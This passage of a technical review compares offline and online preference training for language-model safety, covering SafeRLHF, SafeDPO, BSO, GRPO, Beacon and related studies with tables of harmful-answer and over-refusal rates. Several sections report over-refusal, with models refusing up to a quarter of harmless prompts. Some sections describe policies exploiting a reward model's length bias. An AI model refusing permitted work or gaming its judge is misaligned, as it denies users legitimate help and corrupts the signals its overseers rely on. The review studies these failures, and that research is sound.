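1. **Online data cover a wider range of answers.** They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. Performance hardly improved on three of the four tasks, although the data were the same. General chat was the exception.
2. **The fixed answers are too poor.** They replaced them with pairs written by the best online policies. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model.
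3. **Online training has a better classifier.** The separate preference model did rank pairs more accurately than the offline policies. But policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not write better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers while ranking the fixed pairs slightly worse than chance.
4. **The contrastive loss is at fault.** They tried a loss that only raises the probability of the better answer in each pair. The gap persisted except on general chat. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data matched online training, so the first explanation fares better here.
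5. **Larger policies don't have the problem.** Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the relative gap slowly, without closing it.

The shuffling test is the most informative of these. Replaying the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because the same model receives the same updates. When the order is random, the policy trains on many answers unlike those it would write at that point. Performance held up under light shuffling and dropped only under heavy shuffling. Sampling therefore doesn't have to be exactly on-policy, which is useful because few large training systems achieve that.

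A further test helps explain why excellent answers made such poor offline data. Fixed pairs worked better if the starting model had written at least one of the two answers. Pairs that compared an answer from an early online policy with one from a later policy did worse, even though the answers differed clearly in quality. An offline run can take a first step by learning from answers close to what the starting model writes, much as an online run does, but it gains little from comparing answers the model would rarely write. All the runs also made the dataset's chosen answers less probable, and the offline runs did so most. Razin and colleagues later linked this displacement to lost refusals.

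### Safety and helpfulness on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on safety data, partly to see whether the extra solutions that DPO allows, according to their theorem, cause problems in practice. They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and combined SafeRLHF's separate helpfulness and safety labels into one preference. They preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise.

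| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
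| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Beaver is the model that SafeRLHF released with its data. The safety rate comes from SafeRLHF's cost model, which estimates harm, and the helpfulness score comes from its reward model. Neither was used in the training, but both are learned models that make errors.

PPO, which samples fresh answers, reached a safety rate of 99.5%, compared with 55.4% for plain DPO, but better preparation of the fixed data closed most of that gap. The Alpaca model wrote differently from the models that generated SafeRLHF's answers, and fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe answers before DPO added 16 points. Filtering the data added another 24. Iterative DPO, which also samples fresh answers, was only 4 points safer than the best offline model, and after its first round it was less safe.

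Dropping the pairs of two unsafe answers improved both safety and helpfulness, and the resulting offline model was rated more helpful than the PPO model that started from Alpaca. Dropping the pairs of two safe answers, however, raised the safety rate by 15 points but cut helpfulness by more than 5. Those were the only pairs in which the helpfulness label decided the winner, so safety alone decided it in the remaining data. SafeDPO, a later offline method, also relies on separate safety labels.

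Iterative DPO caught up with PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. Its helpfulness stayed around −3 in all four rounds, compared with +1.69 for PPO. The +4.47 in the last row is a fairer comparison, because that PPO run also started from the model fine-tuned on safe answers. Both methods trained on freshly sampled answers, so fresh sampling can't explain the difference. PPO may do better because it uses the size of each reward, while iterative DPO uses only the order of two answers, but Xu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

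It is also unclear what a helpfulness score of −3 would mean to a user. A terse refusal of a dangerous request can score low, and so can a needless refusal of a harmless one. The two can't be told apart by score without a test set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The pattern seen with Llama 2 also appeared with the original Llama 7B, where iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 100% with helpfulness at −2.79, and PPO reached 98.6% with helpfulness at +0.66.

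PPO's results also depended on careful tuning. On easy programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. With advantage normalisation (rescaling how much better or worse than expected each answer scored), much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model, the success rate reached 44.4%. A badly tuned PPO run could easily do worse than DPO, which may partly explain why published comparisons differ.

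### How often the answers need refreshing

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they date from 2024 and used T5 models of at most 11 billion parameters and the first two generations of Llama. In a more recent experiment at Meta, Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online training with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their offline run also trained on the starting model's own answers, so it differs from the other DPO runs mainly in how old the answers were.

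| Answers refreshed | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 updates | Unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% | Not reported |
| Every update (online DPO) | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| Every update (GRPO) | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Refreshing the answers every ten updates did nearly as well as refreshing them after every update, and both did far better than never refreshing them. This agrees with the shuffling test by Tang and colleagues, which used an older model and a different loss. Refreshing every ten updates also lets many machines generate answers in parallel, because the answers for all ten updates can come from the same version of the model. The tolerable delay depends on the task, since refreshing every 100 updates worked for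 mathematics but made training unstable for general instructions under the settings used.

The instruction-following scores warrant some caution because the reward model favoured long answers, and the online and semi-online policies learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues partly corrected for this by choosing checkpoints on length-adjusted rewards, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length. Still, repeatedly scoring a policy's new answers with the same judge gives training many chances to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In safety training, a comparable weakness would be rewarding refusals too readily.

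Online training on general instructions alone also cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, so improvement on the rewarded task can come with losses on other tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure refusals or harmful answers, so their work does not test whether samples that are ten updates old are fresh enough for safety training.

### How much the separate preference model contributes

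Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO samples new answers and needs a separate preference model to judge them. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested how much of iterative DPO's advantage comes from the preference model. They trained small Pythia models on HH-RLHF and used a larger reward model's preferences as the ground truth. Their preference model started from the same checkpoint as the DPO policy and learned from the same pairs, so it had no extra data and no larger network.

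It nevertheless judged answers better than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. Its estimated preference probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was more accurate at picking the best and worst of up to 16 newly generated answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how each model computes its score. The preference model reduces a whole answer to one number through a single small layer. DPO's implicit reward adds up log-ratios for every token, each computed over the full vocabulary, so it has far more freedom to fit noise in the data. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise the flipped labels, while the preference model stayed at chance.

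If the preference model is what helps, an offline method should be able to use it too. Distilled preference probability policy optimization (DP3O) first trains a preference model on the fixed pairs. It then runs DPO on the same pairs, without needing new answers, using softer labels that mix the original label with the preference model's estimate. For example, if the preference model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of being better and the two are weighted equally, the training target is 80% instead of the 100% that DPO would use.

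| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | Not reported |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | Not reported |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, which is generous given the remaining gap of 4.7 points. They accept that fresh answers are probably part of the explanation too. Their result is also more consistent with that of Tang and colleagues than it first appears. Tang and colleagues found that a policy's skill at ranking fixed pairs poorly predicts the quality of the answers it writes, whereas Zhang and colleagues improved the labels from which the policy learns.

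The noise experiments matter more for safety because they show what happens when the judge is bad. With a 30% chance of each label being flipped, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than DPO (54.4% versus 49.1%), though DP3O did better than either at 59.6%. At 45%, where the labels hold very little information, DPO's win rate was 37.6%, while iterative DPO's was 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three. Each round trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes. A safety judge that systematically misreads some kind of request could cause similar damage, although random label noise only roughly approximates such a judge.

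Part of HH-RLHF concerns harmful requests, but Zhang and colleagues scored everything with a single reward and did not report harm or refusals separately. Their evidence for the preference model is therefore about general answer quality.

### Comparisons that also measure over-refusal

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report both harmful answers and needless refusals, mostly for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows why both measures are needed. DPO on a prepared set of pairs raised an already fairly safe model's safe-response rate from 86.0% to 94.2% on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. Training on pairs selected by a more standard sampling method gave a safe-response rate of 100%, but the model refused nearly half of the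 harmless prompts.

Fixed pairs can also have almost no effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which presents a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop the model's predecessor and an early version of the model from complying with harmful requests. Two attempts used pairs from other sources, and the third paired a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. After the third attempt, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, but the answers it wrote did not change. This is an extreme case of the gap between ranking and writing that Tang and colleagues observed, though one small model is weak evidence.

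*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares DPO with GRPO, which uses freshly sampled answers, on the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The harmful-answer rate, averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, was 26.0% before training, 23.2% after DPO and 20.0% after GRPO. Both trained models refused 2.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 0.4% before training. Fresh sampling had a small advantage with no more over-refusal than DPO, but the two methods also differ in their losses, and neither made the model very safe.

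A fixed dataset of another kind did much better. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the starting model harmful prompts with an added instruction telling it that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted, added ordinary answers to harmless prompts, and ran supervised fine-tuning once on the result, with no rejected answers. The table compares this method with GRPO on four reasoning models, using the results in Chen and colleagues' paper. Each cell gives the average harmful-answer rate over the same three sets, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

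| Model | Before training | Fixed batch (ThinkSafe) | GRPO | GRPO with added safe answers (Beacon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% / 0.8% | 5.8% / 2.8% | 33.0% / 0.8% | 1.9% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% / 0.4% | 5.6% / 1.2% | 20.0% / 2.0% | 2.1% / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% / 1.2% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 30.8% / 6.4% | 21.5% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% / 0.4% | 24.9% / 1.6% | 13.0% / 25.6% | 8.2% / 0.4% |

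On the two Qwen models, training on the fixed batch was far safer than GRPO. On the two DeepSeek models, GRPO led to fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless prompts. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shows most clearly why both rates matter. GRPO roughly halved the fixed batch's harmful-answer rate, but the model refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. Neither fixed data nor fresh sampling avoids over-refusal by itself.

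GRPO's weak results on the Qwen models have a simple explanation in the way it learns. Because it scores answers only relative to others for the same prompt, a group of equally unsafe answers gives no direction towards safety. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely with probability p. A group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is above 99% if p is one half, but below 8% if p is 1%. In a preliminary run with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups contained only unsafe answers. With such a reward, fresh samples are least informative on the prompts where the model most needs to change. The online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues had the same limitation in mathematics, where they skipped every prompt whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect.

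GRPO often includes a small bonus for varied answers, which still changes the model in these groups, where the safety signal is gone. Chen and colleagues prove that if every answer the model can reach is equally unsafe, the bonus flattens the distribution over those answers. With equal weights on the bonus and the KL penalty, two harmful answers with probabilities of 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. The model's answers would be more varied but just as harmful. In their measurements, harmful answers became more varied during training, which is consistent with the proof.

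The fixed batch of Lee and colleagues avoids this problem because the added instruction draws out refusals that the model rarely gives without it. The comparison with GRPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of old versus new samples, since only the fixed batch was generated with that instruction. On Qwen3-0.6B, making the batch and training on it took about 3 hours, compared with 21 for GRPO. The average of the three harmful-answer rates and over-refusal fell from 48.2% to 29.7% with the batch and to 37.0% with GRPO. GRPO scored slightly higher on reasoning, averaging 45.7% compared with 44.0% for the batch.

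Lee and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the batch and to judge harmful answers afterwards, which could make their method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-8B with two other evaluators. The combined error of the fixed batch was 4.5% by the original evaluation, 5.3% by GPT-6 and 4.9% by human raters, while GRPO's was between 15.5% and 16.8%. The large difference doesn't seem to depend on the evaluator. But the two papers give identical scores for the fixed batch on these four models, so they do not count as independent replications of the fixed-batch result.

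Beacon, proposed by Chen and colleagues, combines fixed and fresh answers. For harmful prompts, it adds a supervised term that raises the probability of a safe reference answer, taken from the same data as the fixed batch. This gives the model a target even if all its samples are unsafe. Beacon also drops the least informative samples, rewards helpfulness on harmless prompts, and limits drift from the starting model only on those harmless prompts. In the table, Beacon has a lower harmful-answer rate than either the fixed batch or plain GRPO on every model, with over-refusal of at most 1.2%.

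The parts of Beacon that deal with harmless prompts appear to be its main safeguard against needless refusals. On Qwen3-8B, adding the safe reference answers to filtered GRPO raised the share of safe samples on harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but over-refusal also rose, from 10.2% to 14.4%. Adding the helpfulness reward and the drift limit then cut over-refusal to 1.2%. These over-refusal rates are more useful than the average safety errors in the same breakdown, because one of those averages is 2.36% even though the 14.4% over-refusal rate it supposedly includes would alone add 3.6 points to a four-part average.

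## Fixed datasets with separate safety labels

When Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF's separate safety labels to filter the fixed pairs, DPO lost most of its disadvantage on safety. This suggests that plain DPO may produce unsafe models mainly because a preference label doesn't record whether either answer is acceptable, and that fresh sampling may be a compute-heavy way to make up for that. If so, a fixed dataset that also marks every answer as safe or unsafe could be enough to train a safe model offline.

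### Why one label is not enough

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two answers to the question "How to become a serial killer". The less harmful answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the more helpful one is complete and well structured. An annotator who has to say which is "better" must weigh helpfulness against harm, and the label doesn't record how. It also doesn't show whether the preferred answer was safe or only the less dangerous of two bad answers. Helpfulness scores can't replace safety labels either. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset related to SafeRLHF, the scores of a helpfulness reward model had no significant correlation with the safety labels.

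Safe RLHF therefore collects several labels. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Training has three parts:

1. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model.
2. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model. Rankings alone would determine only the differences between costs, but the labels also fix the zero point, so a positive cost means that an answer is probably unsafe.
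3. PPO maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It subtracts the cost multiplied by a weight, λ, which rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it.

Dai and colleagues ran this procedure three times. In each round, the model being trained wrote new answers and crowdworkers labelled them. From the second round, the researchers also added prompts that had exposed weaknesses. Safe RLHF therefore samples answers and collects human labels online.

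Ji and colleagues compared separate labels with a single mixed label on three Alpaca models. With separate labels, the models' win rates against their starting versions were 3 to 6 points higher on helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 points higher on harmlessness than with the mixed label. But the study used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the mixed one, so the algorithm may explain part of the gain.

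Limiting the average cost also has a weakness, because safe answers can offset a dangerous one. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. Some later methods tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF, for example, replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

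### How SafeDPO uses the labels

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the stricter goal of giving unsafe answers zero probability, so it sets their reward to minus infinity. In the exact solution from which DPO is derived, this achieves that goal, while the relative probabilities of safe answers still depend on helpfulness.

Under this reward a safe answer always beats an unsafe one, so the correct preference follows from the safety labels and no cost model is needed. SafeDPO rearranges the pairs accordingly before training:

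| More helpful answer | Other answer | Change to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | None |
| Safe | Unsafe | None |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap chosen and rejected |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair |

The method would swap the serial-killer pair, making the refusal the chosen answer. Ordinary DPO can then run on the resulting pairs. The method needs helpfulness rankings and safe-or-unsafe labels, but not harmlessness rankings or newly generated answers.

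SafeDPO also adds a margin, Δ, to pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer. If "gap" is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the loss for such a pair is

loss = −log σ( gap − Δ ).

The margin addresses a weakness in DPO's gradient. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds that DPO nearly stops strengthening a refusal once the refusal has gained somewhat more than the harmful answer. At a gap of 3, an update has only about 5% of its maximum strength without the margin, but 99.9% with Δ = 10, the value in the main experiments. However, helpfulness fell when the margin was very large (Δ = 50).

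### What SafeDPO proves, and the objection to its margin

Kim and colleagues first prove that, under a finite penalty for unsafe answers, the best policy approaches the strictly safe one as the penalty grows. This holds if rewards are bounded and the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability on every prompt. The second condition is mild because a refusal is nearly always available. They then prove that the rearranged pairs have the same expected loss as pairs labelled under the minus-infinity reward. Finally, they prove that the choice of Δ does not change which policies are optimal, because an optimal policy already gives unsafe answers zero probability.

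These results justify the swapping rule, but they concern an expected loss and its exact minimum. They don't guarantee that training on about 27,000 pairs will make a harmful answer unlikely if nothing similar appears in the data.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *BSO* that the margin is a heuristic, added after the rest of the loss had been derived. They subtract a finite penalty C from the reward of each unsafe answer and derive the loss from that. The resulting family of losses includes SafeDPO's, with Δ equal to C. The margin can then be interpreted as the amount subtracted from an unsafe answer's reward.

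The objection is fair about where the margin came from, but SafeDPO already included a proof that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged. BSO also keeps SafeDPO's swapping and dropping of pairs, because a penalty large enough to reverse every unsafe preference makes training numerically unstable. In practice, BSO uses a moderate penalty but arranges the pairs as if the penalty were enormous, a combination the derivation doesn't exactly cover.

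### Results against Safe RLHF and plain DPO

The main comparison uses Alpaca 7B, a Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on a SafeRLHF subset of about 30,000 pairs. The first two result columns come from the Beaver reward and cost models, on a scale where the fine-tuned model scores 0 for helpfulness and DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10. The last two come from XSTest with GPT-5.1 as judge, and over-refusal includes partial refusals. SACPO, another offline method, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety.

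| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers | XSTest over-refusal | Harmless answers to unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.0 | 45.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 37.6% | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, only pairs with a safe chosen answer | 9.1 | 49.8% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 3.2% | 84.5% |
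| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO was safer than Safe RLHF at a similar level of helpfulness, and it trained in 23 minutes instead of almost ten hours. Human raters saw a smaller difference in safety, marking 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe, and they marked about half of each as helpful. Models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained with SafeDPO using the same settings, gave harmless answers 95.5% to 97.9% of the time.

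SafeDPO over-refused more than Safe RLHF, fully or partly refusing 31 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts compared with 8. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint, which makes the model cautious about harmless requests that look dangerous. Offline training alone does not explain the over-refusal, since SACPO, also an offline method, refused fewer harmless prompts than Safe RLHF and was slightly safer on the unsafe ones. SafeDPO's extra refusals were not indiscriminate, because subtracting the over-refusal rate from the share of harmless answers to unsafe prompts leaves 87.6 points for SafeDPO and 81.3 for Safe RLHF.

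In the plain DPO rows, labels seem to matter a great deal. Removing pairs with an unsafe chosen answer raised the share of harmless answers only to about half, because it also removed many of the unsafe answers that the model could have learned to reject. Training on harmlessness labels worked better, but it still rewarded the less harmful answer when both were unsafe.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a margin can't replace the swapping rule, but the margin contributes more than this suggests. Their conclusion is clearly right for DPO on helpfulness labels, where a margin of 10 raised the share of harmless answers only from 38.6% to 51.6%. But with harmlessness labels, which already favour the safer answer, the same margin raised it from 76.8% to 93.9%, within about three points of SafeDPO.

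Safe RLHF may also have been at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues cut its batch size to 8 to fit it in memory, and Xu and colleagues had found that PPO benefits from much larger batches. The comparison also appears to use a single round of training, without the repeated human labelling of the original Safe RLHF. It is good evidence that SafeDPO is competitive with little compute, but weaker evidence that fresh sampling adds nothing.

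Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same data and Beaver judges. BSO scored higher than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and using DeepSeek-V4 as the judge produced the same ranking on the Llama model. The gains depended on tuning. On the Qwen model, the best penalty was 30, safety declined at 40 and above, and giving too much weight to pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer made both scores collapse. They did not test over-refusal, SafeDPO's weakest area.

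### Two repairs that use the existing pairs

Since DPO's implicit reward covers every token, training can lower the loss through differences late in a long answer while barely changing the probabilities of the opening words. But a model generates text from left to right, and its first few words often determine whether it refuses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes POET, which cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then runs DPO as usual. This makes the opening a larger share of the longer answer without reweighting individual tokens.

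One study trained two base models on SafeRLHF pairs, with the safer answer in each pair marked as chosen. On AdvBench, judged by Llama Guard 3, the share of safe answers rose from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3 8B. Plain DPO thus seems to have left much of the useful information in the pairs unused. The study included no over-refusal test, so some of the gain could come from models that refuse too readily.

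Removing the difference in length seems to help in its own right, apart from the emphasis on openings. In a test on general chat with Mistral 7B, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 12.9%. Cutting every answer to half its own length raised this to 17.2%, while cutting both answers in a pair to the same length, as POET does, raised it to 24.7%. However, cutting can make a label wrong if the better answer was better only because of its ending. POET reduced performance in one chat setting where about 6% of the quality rankings changed after the cut.

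Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, change the order of the pairs instead. The starting model answers each prompt once, and a small text-embedding model measures whether that answer is closer to the safe or the unsafe answer in the pair. Pairs count as easy if the model's answer is closer to the safe one. Training runs in three stages from easy to hard, and harder pairs are added gradually within each stage. After each stage, the latest policy becomes the new reference model. This resets the gap in the DPO loss to zero, so updates that had shrunk become larger again.

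The researchers used versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose safety training had been removed by others. The harmful-answer rates below are averages over the three models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

| Training on the same pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 19.3% |
| Harder pairs enter gradually, one stage | 13.9% |
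| Three stages with new reference models | 9.9% |

Over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 0% and 1.6% for both plain DPO and the full method. Their accuracies in ranking held-out pairs differed by at most 2.7 points. Plain DPO therefore failed mostly on kinds of requests it had not trained on. In categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data, the full method cut harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5%.

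The full method also made models safer beyond their opening words. In one attack, the researchers forced each model to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. On Qwen3 8B, the attack succeeded 60.0% of the time after plain DPO and 23.5% after the full method. POET does not report a comparable test, and its method might do less well on one because it concentrates on openings.

Ordering needs no new labels, but Kumar and colleagues added some before training. They had GPT-4o-mini check every pair and kept only those with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. This left 11.8% of the pairs from SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini labeled 82.2% of the chosen answers in SafeRLHF unsafe, since the safer of two answers can still be unsafe. That may partly explain why plain DPO did so badly in the POET experiment, which used no such filter. Both arms of the curriculum comparison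 used the filtered data, so filtering can't explain the gap between them.

### A narrow base of data and judges

Most of this evidence comes from SafeRLHF and related datasets. SafeDPO and BSO trained on the same SafeRLHF subset and took their main test prompts from it. Kumar and colleagues repeated their comparison on a larger dataset, BeaverTails, which comes from the same group as SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues report that an Alpaca model wrote 63.6% of SafeRLHF's prompts and an uncensored chat model wrote another 14.0%. A method can handle model-written prompts well and still fail on prompts written by determined people. The tests of POET and curriculum ordering on outside prompts are more informative about this risk.

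The judges are also related to the data, and changing them can reverse a result. Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO only 1.3 when the judges were earlier Beaver models, which closely resemble the reward and cost models used to train Safe RLHF. With later Beaver models, Safe RLHF scored 4.2 and SafeDPO 4.6. General-purpose judges have a different bias. GPT-4 rated a detailed list of scams 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness but rated a refusal that suggested legal ways to earn money 8 to 10, so its helpfulness scores partly measure safety. When GPT-5.1 compared only pairs in which both answers were safe, it still preferred SafeDPO to Safe RLHF about 60% of the time.

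These experiments show that better use of safety labels can make offline training much safer. None of them compares fixed and fresh answers while holding the labels and the loss constant, so they can't show how much fresh answers would add once the labels are equally good.

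## Experiments that vary who wrote the training answers

Answers sampled during training are more recent than those in a public dataset and come from the model being trained. Experiments with fixed data can separate the effects of these two differences. Researchers collect answers to the same prompts from different writers and train one copy of the model on each collection, without sampling new answers during training. Fresh sampling therefore can't explain any difference between the copies. If a model learns best from its own answers, developers could get part of the benefit of online training from a single batch that the model generates in advance.

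Earlier results are mixed. Tang and colleagues found that fixed pairs worked better if the starting model had written at least one of the answers. But Razin and colleagues made two chat models refuse far less often by training them on their own answers.

### Seven sources of answers to the same prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran this kind of experiment on safety data. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF. For 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, they then built one set of preference pairs from each of seven sources and ran DPO separately on each set. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 100 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. In the table, the target is the model being trained, and the last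 two columns give attack success rates.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who compared them | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred answer | Target's | Nobody | 64% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o's | Target's | Nobody | 56% | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | Target's | Nobody | 50% | 54.8% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 26% | 28.3% |
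| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 30% | 22.2% |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's other answer | Human labellers | 27% | 25.7% |
| Target's best | Target's worst | Reward model | 16% | 14.3% |

Training on self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models, and these pairs also did better in a repeat with 10,000 HH-RLHF prompts. Training on GPT-4o's answers produced some of the least safe models, even though those answers look like the best examples available.

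Wang and colleagues also report that the source of the answers hardly affects general ability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was between 56% and 58% for every source. However, those scores come from separate models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't measure how safety training affected the general ability of the models in the table.

### How much of the gap comes from authorship

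The largest gap in the table is between sources whose answers were compared and sources whose answers were not. The three without a comparison averaged 54% to 57%, and the four with one averaged 14% to 28%. Without a comparison, the target's answer is always the rejected one, even if it is a good refusal. The dataset's preferred answer may be only the less harmful of two bad ones, which Kumar and colleagues found to be common in SafeRLHF. Many of the pairs in the first row may therefore have trained the model to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal.

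GPT-4o's answers are less likely to be harmful, but the target model may have refused too. If it did, the pair favours one refusal over another, which can cause the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe. A cleaner test would mix answers from GPT-4o and the target, then use the reward model to select the best and worst. Wang and colleagues describe this variant but don't include it in their table of safety results.

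The fairest comparison is between self-generated pairs and pairs from the pool of eleven models, because the same reward model selected both. This comparison gives weaker evidence that authorship matters. Self-generated pairs led to attack success rates that were 10 to 15 points lower on three models, but only 2 or 3 points lower on the other three. With 100 prompts, a single attack success rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so each of the small gaps could be due to chance. All six gaps favor self-generated pairs, which is better evidence, but the six tests are not independent because they share the same prompts and judge.

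The ranking reverses when the evaluator is keyword matching instead of GPT-4o. By keyword matching, the eleven-model pool had the lowest attack success rate on five models and tied with self-generated pairs on the sixth. Its average was 36%, compared with 54% for self-generated pairs. But keyword matching is less reliable. It gave one Mistral model an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 3% when GPT-4o was the evaluator. Wang and colleagues' examples suggest a reason. A Llama 2 model trained on its own answers refused with "We cannot provide any assistance", while one trained on the pool began "Sorry, but I can't complete this task." A list of standard refusal phrases could easily include the second wording and miss the first. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, but they are the only evidence for preferring self-generated pairs to the pool.

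Wang and colleagues also give no attack success rate for the models before DPO, so the unjudged pairs may have made the models less safe or may only have failed to make them safer. They did not test for over-refusal either, and a reward model that favours cautious answers could have produced a model that refuses too much.

### The linear-separability account

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of mixed sources to a shortcut. If GPT-4o writes every chosen answer and the target model writes every rejected one, the target can lower the DPO loss by learning to tell the two writers apart, without learning anything about harm. They tested how easy this is by training a linear classifier to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped when the target had written both.

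The training losses fit this explanation. The DPO loss fell to almost zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly with self-generated pairs. Once the loss is that low, DPO's updates are very small, so the model can learn little more, even if it has picked up only differences in style.

A theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain why the writer could matter. Let π⁺(y) and π⁻(y) be the probabilities of answer y among the chosen and the rejected answers to a prompt. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

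π₀(y) · ( π⁺(y) / π⁻(y) )^(1/β).

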